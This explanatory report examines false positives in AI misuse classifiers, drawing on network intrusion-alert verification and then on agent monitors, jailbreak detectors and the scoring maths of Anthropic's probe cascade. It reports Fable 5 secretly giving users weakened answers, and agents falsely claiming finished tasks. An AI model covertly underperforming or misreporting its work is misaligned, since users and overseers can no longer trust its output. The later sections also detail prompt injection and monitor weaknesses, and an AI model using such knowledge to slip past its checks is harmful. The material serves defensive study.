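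Users also care whether they can see a safeguard at work. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release over limits on requests about building advanced AI models. Under these limits, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even at that low rate, any customer who did related work could wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, and someone wrongly affected would not have known to complain. Anthropic later replaced the hidden limits with a fallback to an Opus model.

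The provider loses some business when it flags harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the interventions are a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. For people defending a network, delay may be the more serious problem. Campbell argues that refusals slow the response to an attack while attackers face no equivalent restriction, but the study counted refusals and did not measure delays.

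When staff review flags, false positives take up their time. If each review takes five minutes, the 5,095 flags per million exchanges in the previous section's example would take about 425 hours. The better effect check would leave about 335 alerts, or 28 hours of work. If the check found no evidence in 30% of cases and all of those went to staff, the total would rise to about 147 hours. These savings apply only to flags that a person would otherwise read, and most fallbacks happen automatically.

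Finding and correcting false positives also requires records of harmless conversations. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find mistaken flags. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic has since announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which business customers store the data and by default do any human review themselves, which protects their privacy but gives them some of the reviewing work. An effect check that depends on a user's later behaviour would also need stored records, including those of people who turn out to be harmless.

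Fallback rates do not measure wrongful bans or mistaken reports to the police, which harm each person far more than a weaker answer does. Someone who gets a weaker answer can rephrase the question, but a wrongly banned user loses the service until an appeal succeeds, and an appeal cannot undo a police visit. A provider could reasonably take a day to check what the flagged requests led to before closing an account, as long as it limits what the user can do in the meantime.

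## How does network security verify an alert?

Network operators struggled with false alarms long before AI providers did. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when something resembles an attack. In *APHRODITE*, Bolzoni and Etalle cite a month of monitoring in which each sensor produced more than 15,000 alerts a day, and an estimate that up to 99% of alarms can be false.

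Many network intrusion detection systems, including the free program Snort, search traffic for signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. One signature is the character sequence "../", which an attacker can put into a web address to reach files that the site's owner did not mean to publish. Bolzoni and Zambon (2007), in *Network Intrusion Detection Systems False Positive Reduction Through Anomaly Detection*, show that an ordinary web page can trigger this signature by using the same characters to load a picture. If an operator switches the signature off, Snort will miss the real attacks that use it. Alert verification lets the operator leave it on, because a second test checks each match before anyone is alerted.

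### Testing the target

In 2004, Kruegel and Robertson introduced a verification method that tests whether an attack could have worked. *Using Alert Verification to Identify Successful Intrusion Attempts* (Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna, 2004) describes the steps. When Snort raises an alert, the verification program takes the CVE number of the flaw under attack and looks for a matching script in Nessus, a tool that scans computers for known weaknesses. If Nessus has no matching script, the result is "undetermined". Otherwise, the program runs the script against the target machine and marks the attack as successful if the machine has the weakness, or unsuccessful if it doesn't.

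The scan shows only that a machine is vulnerable, so an attack labeled "successful" may still have failed. Kruegel and colleagues also tested for actual effects, using three worms that infect Linux computers. After an alert about the worm Slapper, the program logged in to the target and looked for the file in which Slapper stores a copy of itself. For the other two worms, it checked whether a particular network port was open. The researchers launched each worm against both vulnerable and repaired software. Snort by itself raised an alert every time, but with these tests added, only successful infections led to alerts.

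Both methods have risks. An attacker who has taken over a machine can delete the traces. A scan can crash the service it tests, and an attacker could trigger alerts to cause that crash. An operator could avoid live scans by keeping a list of the software on every machine, but an outdated list would lead the program to dismiss real attacks.

In the main experiment, the vulnerability scan cut 6,659 alerts about a test machine to 24, all of them correct. Nessus also generated some of the attacks it verified, so it probably had a suitable script more often than it would in practice. The researchers also ran two honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, for 14 days. The program dismissed 98% of the 164,415 alerts about the Linux machine and more than 99% of the 79,198 alerts about the Windows machine. A manual check confirmed that all the dismissed attacks had failed.

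Nearly all of these dismissed alerts, however, seem to have been non-relevant positives, meaning alerts about real attacks on software that the machine didn't run or that lacked the weakness. The main complaint about AI misuse classifiers, by contrast, is that they flag people who aren't attacking anything. A vulnerability scan is poorly suited to catching that kind of error, because if Snort mistakes a harmless request for an attack on a weakness that the machine does have, the scan confirms the alert.

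Heyman and colleagues combined several tests into one score, from 0 for an alert that is probably false or irrelevant to 1 for one that is probably correct. Their example is an alert about trinoo, a program that makes hijacked computers flood a target with traffic. The test of whether the attack could reach its target gave 0 because a firewall had blocked the connection. A scan of the target found nothing unusual, which also gave 0. The sensor's reliability counted as 0.7, and the vulnerability test gave no result because the alert didn't refer to a known weakness. The weighted score was 0.107. When the system has too little information about the network, it gives the alert a high score to avoid missing a real attack. Heyman and colleagues conclude that verification shifts the difficulty to gathering accurate information about the network and possible attacks.

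### Reading the server's reply

A monitoring system can also use the server's reply to help verify an alert, without scanning the server or logging in to it. In 2003 Sommer and Paxson extended Bro, another intrusion detection system, with signatures that cover both a request and its reply. A web server begins each reply with a three-digit status code. Codes that start with 4 mean the server couldn't or wouldn't fulfil the request, so a signature that includes the reply can filter out many failed attacks.

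In *Verify Results of Network Intrusion Alerts Using Lightweight Protocol Analysis*, Zhou, Carlson and Bishop worked out which server replies to expect from different attacks. If an attacker asks for a vulnerable program that isn't on the server, the server returns status code 404, "Not Found", and the attack has failed. A buffer overflow, which feeds a program more data than it has room for, may crash the program and produce code 500. They count this as a success for the attacker. If the reply doesn't follow the rules of the protocol, the attacker may have replaced the server program with a command line.

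Many replies are ambiguous, and Zhou and colleagues would rather report a failed attack than miss a successful one, so they generally preferred to list the codes that indicate failure and raise an alert on everything else. They tested their rules on recorded traffic from three honeypots. Alerts fell from 16,989 to 2,841 on one Windows machine, from 13,660 to 1,242 on another, and from 4,978 to 152 on a Linux machine. The additional rules made Snort about 20% slower over a full recording.

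The researchers examined the Linux alerts by hand. Of the 152 alerts the rules kept, 77 concerned successful attacks, and the researchers saw no successful attacks among the alerts the rules dismissed. By a rough calculation, precision rose from about 1.5% to 51%. In the notation used earlier for an effect check, *s* (the share of true flags it confirms) was 1 and *g* (the share of false flags it confirms) was about 0.015. Some of the remaining false alerts arose because the Linux server answered "200 OK" to an attack on Microsoft's server software, as a Microsoft server would have.

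This is a very good result, but "false" again mostly means that an attack failed. Zhou and colleagues assume that the detector has correctly identified an attack and that only the outcome is unknown. Their method can also label an attack as failed when the attacker got what they wanted. For example, an attacker looking for a vulnerable program learns that it exists from a 403 "Forbidden" response, even though the server refused the request.

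### How ATLANTIDES works

Bolzoni and colleagues designed ATLANTIDES to dismiss alerts about harmless traffic too. It works with signature-based detectors such as Snort and with anomaly detectors, which build a statistical model of normal traffic and flag traffic that differs too much from it.

Suppose an attacker types a database command into a website's search box, hoping the site will run it and return its users' passwords. The input detector, which examines incoming traffic, flags the request and sends a pre-alert to a correlation engine. Staff don't see the pre-alert yet. The engine records the network addresses of both computers and marks the connection between them as suspicious.

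An output anomaly detector meanwhile compares the site's responses with a model of what the site normally sends. If the response contains a table of passwords, it will probably differ sharply from the usual pages, and the correlation engine sends the alert to the staff. If the response is an ordinary page of search results, the engine discards the pre-alert as a false positive.

The engine also sends an alert if the server hasn't responded within 60 seconds, because the attack may have crashed the server or taken over the program that should have answered. Bolzoni and colleagues cite experiments in which most buffer overflows against a web server produced no response. Few false positives should get through this way, because web servers normally answer harmless requests. The operator can change the waiting time.

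The researchers used their own anomaly detector, POSEIDON, to examine the output. It sorts packets, the small units in which data travel over a network, into groups with similar content. It then measures how much the frequencies of byte values in a packet differ from what is normal for its group. Because POSEIDON measures only how unusual the data are for that server, it doesn't recognize a password as such, and the operator has to train it on a large amount of the server's own traffic. It also needs unencrypted traffic or the keys to decrypt it.

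The system's precursor, APHRODITE, had the same design but also confirmed an alert despite a normal response if the request was unusual enough to far exceed the input detector's threshold, or if the same connection contained many suspicious packets. These rules prevent the system from mistakenly dismissing strong flags, but they also confirm some that are wrong. ATLANTIDES kept only the rule about missing responses.

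### What the tests found

Bolzoni and colleagues tested ATLANTIDES on traffic to and from a busy web server at the University of Twente, and on DARPA 1999, a public collection of simulated network traffic with staged attacks and a list of when they occurred. The table gives the number of false positives in packets, with *g* in the last column. HTTP carries web pages, FTP transfers files, SMTP delivers email, and Telnet lets a user type commands on a remote computer.

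| Data | Input detector | Service | Before | After | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | POSEIDON | HTTP | 1,683 | 774 | 0.46 |
| DARPA | POSEIDON | HTTP | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| DARPA | POSEIDON | FTP | 3,303 | 373 | 0.11 |
| DARPA | POSEIDON | SMTP | 6,476 | 2,797 | 0.43 |
| DARPA | POSEIDON | Telnet | 63,776 | 56,885 | 0.89 |
| DARPA | Snort | HTTP | 599 | 5 | 0.01 |
| DARPA | Snort | FTP | 875 | 317 | 0.36 |
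| DARPA | Snort | Telnet | 391 | 6 | 0.02 |

The share of attacks detected stayed the same in every test. False positives fell by at least half in seven of the eight tests, which is how Bolzoni and colleagues summarise their results. But the exception, Telnet with POSEIDON, produced most of the false positives. Across the four DARPA services together, POSEIDON's false positives fell only 18%, from 73,570 to 60,055, an improvement that a security team with that mix of traffic would hardly have noticed. With Snort, they fell 82%.

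The unchanged detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Bolzoni and Etalle explain that their tables give the lowest false-positive rate they measured without losing any detections, and the *ATLANTIDES* tables contain the same figures. The tests therefore show that a suitable threshold existed for each case, but not that an operator could have found it in advance. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest setting the threshold at three quarters of the largest deviation seen in training, which they say usually works reasonably well.

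The counting method also favours the system. An attack counts as detected if the system correctly flags at least one of its packets, while every harmless packet it flags counts as a separate false positive. ATLANTIDES could therefore discard most of the correct flags on an attack without lowering the reported detection rate. One confirmed flag out of many might be enough for an AI provider that bans accounts, but it would not be enough for one that blocks individual replies, because every harmful reply that the check wrongly clears would reach the user.

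On the university data, the authors classified the alerts themselves and counted 33 attack detections. They labelled only what POSEIDON had flagged, so the reported detection rate of 100% leaves out any attack that POSEIDON missed. The sample is also so small that a check that wrongly dismisses 8% of attacks would still confirm all 33 about one time in 16. After verification, 774 packets were still falsely flagged, or about 23 for each attack.

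DARPA 1999 has many more attacks and an independent list of them, but other researchers have criticised it as unrealistic. Bolzoni and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used DARPA 1999 because no other public collection had enough data for repeatable tests. Its simulated users may behave more regularly than real ones, which would make normal responses easier to recognise. The web traffic results fit this suspicion, since POSEIDON's *g* was 0 on the DARPA web servers and 0.46 on the real one, but the DARPA figure is based on only 15 false positives.

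### Why did Telnet do so badly?

Bolzoni and colleagues attribute the Telnet result to the variety of Telnet's output. A user can issue hundreds of commands with different results, while web, file and email servers exchange information in well-defined formats. An output detector can't easily recognise an abnormal response if normal responses have little in common, which is also a concern for language models.

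Variety can't be the whole explanation, though, because ATLANTIDES cut Snort's false positives on Telnet from 391 to 6, and the output was no less varied in that test. The two input detectors must have differed in which harmless packets they flagged, which attacks they caught, or both.

POSEIDON and the output detector may have made the same mistakes, since they are the same kind of program applied to traffic in opposite directions. A harmless user who types rare commands sends unusual input and probably receives unusual output, so both detectors may flag the same session. Snort instead searches for specific patterns, which can occur in otherwise ordinary sessions.

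The output detector's threshold may also have contributed. To keep every detection, the output detector had to be sensitive enough to confirm the least conspicuous attack that the input detector had caught. POSEIDON caught 95% of the Telnet attacks and Snort only 27%. If Snort caught mainly the more blatant attacks, a less sensitive threshold would have been enough to confirm them, and fewer harmless sessions would have exceeded it.

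On FTP, where POSEIDON again caught far more attacks, ATLANTIDES worked better with POSEIDON (*g* = 0.11) than with Snort (*g* = 0.36), although each of these explanations predicts the opposite. So the variety of Telnet's output may well matter, but mainly when the two detectors share mistakes or when the output detector has to be very sensitive. The published tests don't separate these causes. Testing POSEIDON with a different kind of output detector would show how many of the 56,885 remaining false positives came from using the same method twice.

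### Tracing what an event caused

Other researchers reduced false alerts without looking at responses. Bolzoni and colleagues describe work by Julisch, who found that a few persistent causes produced most alerts and reported that removing them reduced alerts by 87%. They also describe a program by Pietraszek that learned from analysts' verdicts on earlier alerts and cut false positives on the DARPA data by over 30%. These figures come from different data, so they don't show which method is best.

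Later researchers looked for effects on the computers themselves instead of in network traffic. A computer can log which programs start other programs, which files each program opens and which machines it contacts. Security researchers call this record provenance and use it to trace a suspicious event back to its origin and forward to its consequences, even if the event produced no reply that a network monitor could examine.

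In the example of the office backup script, the suspicious event is a program encrypting hundreds of documents. The encryption can look the same on two computers even when the events around it are very different. On one computer, the log might show that a scheduled task started the program, as on every other night that year, and that the program then contacted the usual backup server. On the other, the log might show that an email attachment opened a command line that started the program, and that the program then contacted a server no computer in the office had used before.

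*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that automates this kind of comparison. Mercer (2019) explains in *Hassan's NoDoze Brings Triage to Security* that it uses a computer system's history to judge which activities are normal. It represents the events connected to an alert as a graph, gives them anomaly scores, and spreads the scores along the links between them. It then combines these scores into a total for the alert. An alert can therefore score highly because of a chain of slightly odd events, but may not if it has only one odd event in a familiar chain. Analysts receive the alerts ranked from most to least suspicious.

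*NODOZE* tests its system on 364 alerts at NEC Labs America, a corporate research laboratory, where it consistently ranked the true alerts above the false ones. One abstract of the paper estimates that letting analysts ignore alerts ranked below a cutoff would reduce false alarms by 84% and save more than 90 hours of investigation a week. The conference's page for the paper gives 86%. Both figures correspond to a *g* of about 0.15. That is much better than ATLANTIDES achieved on the real web server, but the two systems handled different kinds of alerts, and 364 alerts from one organisation are a small sample.

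Ranking alerts also makes mistakes less harmful. An analyst with time to spare can still find a true alert that was ranked too low, but nobody sees one that ATLANTIDES wrongly discards. This advantage disappears if the organisation automatically discards alerts ranked below the cutoff.

*Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) applies provenance to commercial-style security tools that match events on a computer against known attacker behaviour. These tools also raise many false alarms, and analysts must search through large amounts of low-level log data to decide whether an alert is real.

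Tracing takes time even when a program does it. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that provenance methods can need more than a minute to inspect one alert, and its own system uses clustering and fast search instead. Mercer cites an estimate by the security company FireEye that a large organisation's security team receives about 17,000 alerts a week. At a minute each, checking them one after another would take about 283 hours, and a week has only 168. Several computers working in parallel could keep up, and a minute's delay matters little to an analyst who already has a backlog. But malicious software that has begun encrypting an office's documents may encrypt many more of them in that minute.

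## Why are AI outputs harder to check than network traffic?

ATLANTIDES relies on four features of web servers. A server's normal responses are similar enough for a program to model. A successful attack usually makes the response unusual. Success has a clear technical meaning, such as the server sending out its table of passwords. And the evidence arrives on the same connection, usually within seconds. Bolzoni and Zambon argue that most attacks disturb the output: an attack that crashes a service gets no response, a refused break-in usually produces an error message, and an attack that alters data changes what the server normally sends. They assume that harmless requests have no unusual effect.

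Chat replies meet hardly any of these conditions. Agents meet more of them, particularly if they do one fixed job.

### Is normal output regular?

A website sends many of the same pages repeatedly, so a program can learn roughly what to expect. Bolzoni and colleagues trained theirs on about three hours of traffic. But even web traffic varies a good deal. The university server in the ATLANTIDES tests sent PDF documents and software as well as web pages, and the output check removed only about half of its false positives.

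A chat model writes each reply from scratch. One user can ask for a sonnet, tax advice and a recipe in Welsh on the same afternoon, and a statistical model broad enough to accept all three as normal would flag very little as abnormal. Generated code is more regular on the surface because it must follow the grammar of a programming language, but that doesn't help much with the office script, since the administrator's version and the thief's follow the same grammar.

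An agent's tool calls have a fixed form, consisting of a tool's name, the arguments the agent sends and the response it receives. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how well this form reveals attacks. In the main dataset, attackers had changed what agents sent to their tools, what they received, or both. One detector used only tool names, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments. Its AUROC was 0.64, meaning it would rank a random attacked session above a random harmless one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used numerical representations of what the arguments and responses meant reached 0.917. Zavrak concludes that the analogy with network traffic "breaks down in practice" because these attacks change the content of a call but not its form.

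The outward form can also look more informative than it is. The detector without content scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.64 when the test tasks were new. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task. A provider that modelled normal behaviour from last month's agent sessions could make the same mistake and flag customers for starting a new kind of project.

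### Does misuse make the output unusual?

A good phishing email works because it looks like an ordinary message from a bank, so a model's reply containing one is fluent, polite and statistically unremarkable. A harmless reply can be much more unusual. For example, someone programming a display of coloured lights might ask for 400 lines of hexadecimal numbers, which resemble almost nothing else the model wrote that day. A detector that measures rarity would therefore clear the phishing request and confirm the flag on the harmless one.

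Sommer and Paxson described this difficulty for networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on machine learning in intrusion detection. An anomaly detector flags activity that differs from what it has learned, but the operator needs to know whether the activity is an attack. They call this a semantic gap. The gap is much wider for a chat reply than for a web server's output, where it is often small because there are few innocent reasons for a search page to return a table of passwords.

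An effect check for AI therefore has to judge what an output means, and a list of suspicious patterns is a poor substitute for that judgement. In *StepShield*, a monitor that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue agent behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless cases, while the language-model judge flagged only 5.6% of harmless cases. If the pattern matcher were used as a second check with the same error rates, it would multiply the odds that an alert is correct by only about 1.1.

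A language model won't necessarily classify text by its meaning, though. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that filters based on large models still flag harmless text about history or medicine because it contains terms such as "bomb" or "commit suicide". *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a similar failure with agents. Del Rosario trained a language model on security examples, about 90% of which concerned attacks, and gave it 30 activity logs to classify. The model cleared none of the 15 harmless logs, labelling 10 malicious and 5 suspicious. One log that it classified as data theft recorded a routine that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. The sample is tiny, but the harmless logs recorded the sort of office work that an effect check should clear.

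Attacks on agents also differ from misuse by their users. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that protects an agent from instructions hidden in the emails or documents it reads. In one example, an attacker wants the agent to email a colleague whom the user also sometimes wants to email, so the address is the same in both cases. The system traces where the agent got the address and blocks the message if the address came from an outside document and the user never asked for an email.

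That comparison works because Sequeira and colleagues assume the user is trustworthy. When the thief asks an agent to copy the office's documents to an outside server and the agent does so, the action matches the request, so a check for departures from the user's wishes would find nothing wrong. To catch the thief, a provider has to compare the action with its own policy, which requires knowing whose documents they are.

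### What counts as success?

When Zhou and colleagues verified alerts from web servers, they could often tell from a status code whether an attack had failed. A model's reply can partly succeed. A model asked to repair the office script might refuse, or it might explain in general terms why such scripts lose their permissions, which would help a competent programmer but few others. It might also return a script that doesn't run, or one that works on every computer in the office.

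A broken script is the hardest output to grade. If a thief asks for a script and its only fault is a missing bracket, he can fix it in a minute, so recording the output as a failure would overlook real help. If the script calls functions that don't exist, he may have gained nothing. How much a partial or faulty answer helps depends on what the user already knows, which can't be determined from the reply alone. Even a refusal can give the user useful information if it explains which part of the request was dangerous.

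The provider can run code on an isolated machine, which makes its technical outcome much clearer than that of prose. But the administrator's script also encrypts and uploads documents when it works, so a successful run is no evidence of misuse. In the network examples, success was evidence of an attack because only an attacker would have obtained the passwords. With AI, harmless users also get what they asked for, probably more often than malicious users do, because the model is less likely to refuse them.

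Checking only whether the model answered could therefore make alerts less accurate. The invented classifier from earlier produced 95 correct flags and 5,000 false ones. Suppose the model fully answers 60% of the flagged misuse and 90% of the flagged harmless requests. If the provider raises alerts only for full answers, 57 correct alerts and 4,500 false ones remain. Precision falls from 1.9% to about 1.3%, and the provider misses 38 cases of misuse that the classifier had flagged.

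Effects are more useful for recognising jailbreaks, because a harmless prompt wouldn't be expected to break a model's safeguards. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effects instead of their wording. With 1% of harmless inputs flagged, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all attempts, since it isn't meant to catch failed ones. The lower figure matters if a provider bans people for trying, because the monitor would miss nearly a fifth of attempts. Some of the false positives came from a moderation tool that reacted to particular keywords in harmless replies, so a monitor that checks effects can still make mistakes about wording.

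As with network traffic, an agent's success usually has a technical meaning, such as whether a file is on the other server, but the agent's own account is poor evidence of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have finished a task when the state of the system shows they haven't. In some parts of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, agents made such claims in 45% to 48% of failures, though in only 3% in the telecom part. Language models that judged the agents' records were bad at spotting these false claims. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task description.

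Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on the same test. This counts somewhat against the view that a check should judge meaning, although the test covered one narrow kind of failure and the classifiers were fitted to that setting. For high-stakes uses, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends comparing the agent's record directly with the state of the system. A provider needs access to the system to do that, and it often can't access a customer's computers.

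### Where and when does the effect appear?

An AI provider can't easily check whether a chat reply led to harm, because any harm happens when the user acts on the reply. The user might send a phishing email or run a script a month later, on a computer the provider has no connection to. The reply itself is in one respect easier to check than a web response, because the provider generates it and doesn't have to match outgoing traffic to an incoming request or wait to see whether anything comes back.

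Bolzoni and colleagues thought it would be difficult for an attacker to defeat ATLANTIDES by delaying the server's response, and they knew of no example. A chat user can delay the effect without any skill by copying a script from the AI's output and running it later.

ATLANTIDES treats a missing response as confirmation of an alert. If an AI provider applied this rule to code that users copy elsewhere, it would confirm nearly every flag, including false ones, because it rarely learns what happened to the code.

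An agent's record holds more of the evidence in one place, because each tool's response returns to the model before the next step. If an upload fails, the error message is in the record within seconds. But some effects come later, such as when an agent schedules a script for midnight and the only response is that the computer has accepted the schedule.

A provider may also have to choose between checking early and checking with more information. Zavrak's detector works on complete sessions, so it suits later investigation but can't stop a harmful action in progress. It also needs to read the content of the calls. Zavrak notes that if a customer's privacy rules forbid this, the weak version without content may be the only option.

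### Which AI signals are regular?

Refusals are probably the most regular output a chat model produces. Models decline in a limited range of phrases, and when one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, the response carries a fixed label. A simple program could recognise most refusals. A refusal suggests that the user received little help, but it doesn't show whether the user was an attacker, since Campbell's student defenders were refused quite often.

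*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studies a narrow application, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The system learns the usual order of tool calls from normal runs, divides those runs into short units, and derives rules such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". When it checks a new run, it first flags the run if any unit has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, it then checks whether they make sense together. The second check is needed because a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department may use a common sequence of tools, which the first check would miss.

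In an application like this, an unusual action is much better evidence of misuse than in open conversation. A patient has few good reasons to ask a hospital agent to run administrative commands. But the profile fits only one application, so a company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses would need a separate profile for each, and the businesses themselves are better placed to build them.

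File and network operations can be almost as regular when the computers have a steady routine, such as the nightly backup in the provenance example. A programmer's laptop is less predictable, because installing unfamiliar software and connecting to new servers are part of the job. The tool calls of a general-purpose agent are regular in form but can have almost any content. Generated code is even harder to profile, and open-ended prose is the least regular. This order is only a rough guide, because the evidence for it comes from different systems and datasets.

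The next table gives results for several monitors of AI agents. Recall is the share of attacks or abnormal runs that a monitor caught. The false-positive rates for Liu and colleagues are calculated from their precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs.

| Monitor | Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and colleagues | Own benchmark, seven narrow agents | 96.8% | 3.6% |
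| Sequeira and colleagues | Tasks from two older benchmarks | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, best language model | Hospital agent | 96.3% | About 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, weakest language model | Hospital agent | 93.3% | About 36% |
| Zavrak, decision trees | Main dataset, new tasks | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, decision trees | Second dataset, shorter sessions | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Del Rosario | 30 activity logs | 60% | 66.7% |

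Only Sequeira et al. and Liu et al. built systems that learn what a particular agent normally does. Zavrak and Del Rosario trained their detectors on examples of attacks. None of the tests measured how well a monitor separates harmless users from harmful ones after a misuse classifier has flagged both.

The drop in performance on the two older benchmarks is the most worrying result for an effect check. Sequeira and colleagues trained their system on thousands of harmless runs per agent and had extended these older benchmarks to make their own, yet the system blocked more than a third of the harmless runs. Some of the blocked runs used new sequences of tools. In others, the user had let the agent take an address or another important detail from a document, which the system classified as an attacker's interference. If the recall and false-positive rates were the same among flagged requests,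 the system would multiply the odds that an alert is correct by about 27 on familiar tasks but by only 2.6 on the older benchmarks.

A simpler version with fixed rules blocked 20.9% of the harmless runs on the older benchmarks, so the more sophisticated model of normal behaviour did worse on unfamiliar work. Using a language model for every decision wouldn't necessarily solve this either. On Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark, their language-model judge alone blocked 2% of harmless runs with a carefully tuned prompt and 18% with a basic one.

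The final table compares ordinary web responses with chat replies and agents' actions on the four assumptions behind alert verification.

| Assumption | Web responses | Chat replies | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output is regular enough to model | Mostly, for a single site | No, apart from refusals | In form, yes; in content, mainly for narrow tasks |
| A successful attack makes output abnormal | Often | Seldom; harmful text can be quite ordinary | Sometimes, if the agent leaves its usual work |
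| Success has a clear technical meaning | Usually | No; an answer can help a little or a lot | Usually, but harmless users succeed too |
| The effect appears on the same connection within seconds | Usually | The reply does, but its use does not | Many tool results do; scheduled jobs and later harm do not |

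## Does reading the model's reply reduce false positives?

A chat provider can check the model's reply more easily than any other downstream effect of a request. The reply shows what the user received, though it seldom reveals why they asked.

### Three ways to judge one request

Suppose a classifier flags the request to repair the office script. A request-only classifier gives it the same score whether the model refuses, explains the fault in general terms, or returns working code. A reply-only classifier can distinguish these outcomes and would probably clear the refusal and the explanation, but it has to score the code without the user's description of the backup routine. A classifier that reads both the request and the reply could check whether the code sends the documents to the server the user described or to another address.

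None of the three can distinguish the administrator from the thief if both tell the same story and receive the same code. Reading the reply helps when the model gave the user nothing dangerous, but a harmless reply doesn't always mean the flag was a false positive. If someone asks how to kill a process and receives a command for closing a program, the reply shows that the request was innocent and the flag was wrong. When someone asks for ransomware and the model refuses, the flag is still correct if the provider's rules cover attempts.

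The result also depends on how the provider combines its judgments of the request and the reply. An effect check requires both to look harmful, so reading the reply can only remove alerts. If the provider instead acts when either one looks harmful, reading the reply can only add alerts. Anthropic's classifiers work more like this.

### From separate classifiers to an exchange classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published system, which used one classifier for requests and another for replies. After every token (a word or part of a word), the reply classifier produced a new score estimating whether the complete reply would be harmful. Either classifier could stop the conversation.

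Sharma and colleagues measured what each part added by replaying a sample of attacks from their red-teaming. With Claude's safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier cut it to 0.5%. Reading the reply therefore improved recall, but this comparison doesn't show its effect on harmless users.

The exchange classifier of 2026 replaced the two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues gave it no special training, but let their existing request classifier keep reading as the model wrote its reply. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. A weakness counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The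 number of serious weaknesses per attempt fell by about half, but a count of two is so small that the drop could easily be due to chance.

The exchange classifier scores the request first, so it can block a request before the model writes a reply that would have shown the request was harmless. Once the reply begins, the classifier can stop it at each new batch of text. This makes the classifier good at catching disguised attacks, but it is not an effect check.

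### The cascade

Running the exchange classifier on everything cost 50% more computation than the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a classifier about a third as expensive in front of a newer exchange classifier. In their final system a probe does the first screening, and any exchange that scores above the probe's threshold goes to the second classifier. The final score is a weighted sum:

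*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

Each *z* is a raw score, and a positive score points towards harm. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −6, the final score is −0.5. With an illustrative final threshold of 0, the system would let that exchange continue even though the probe's score was positive.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of what it received. That rate is weak evidence of a good effect check, because the developers had set the probe to send on far more than they would ever block. Both stages also read the same exchange, so the second stage has no additional evidence about what happened. Its advantage is that it is more capable and makes different mistakes. On attack data, the scores of the probe and the second classifier were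 less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues don't report that correlation for harmless exchanges, where it would matter most for false positives, but they found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Kramár and colleagues use a different rule for their Gemini cascade. It clears requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But a harmless request with a very high probe score is flagged without the language model reviewing it. An effect check would have to cover these requests too, because some of the most confident flags are wrong.

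### How the probe handles a brief spike

For the token at position *t*, Anthropic's probe computes a raw score:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = *W* · *ψ*<sub>t</sub> + *b*

Here *ψ*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations that the main model computes at that token, *W* is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. *W* · *ψ*<sub>t</sub> is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns the raw score into a probability, so a raw score of 0 becomes 50%.

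If one high score were enough to stop a reply, a single odd word could block a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the latest *M* tokens:

*z̄*<sub>t</sub> = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−M+1</sub>) / *M*

They set *M* to 16. Suppose that in a history lesson 15 tokens score −4 and one, the name of a poison, scores 8. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of the 16 scores is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens scored 3, the average would be 3 and the probability about 95%, so consistently high scores still produce a high probability of harm.

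When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window because the system then has to store only one number:

*e*<sub>t</sub> = *α* × *z*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *e*<sub>t−1</sub>

Here *e*<sub>t</sub> is the running average at token *t*, and *α* is the weight of the newest token. In the history lesson, an *α* of 1/8 turns the spike into an average of −2.5, a probability of about 8%. An *α* of 1/2 gives an average of 2, or about 88%, so too large a weight would remove most of the protection against such spikes.

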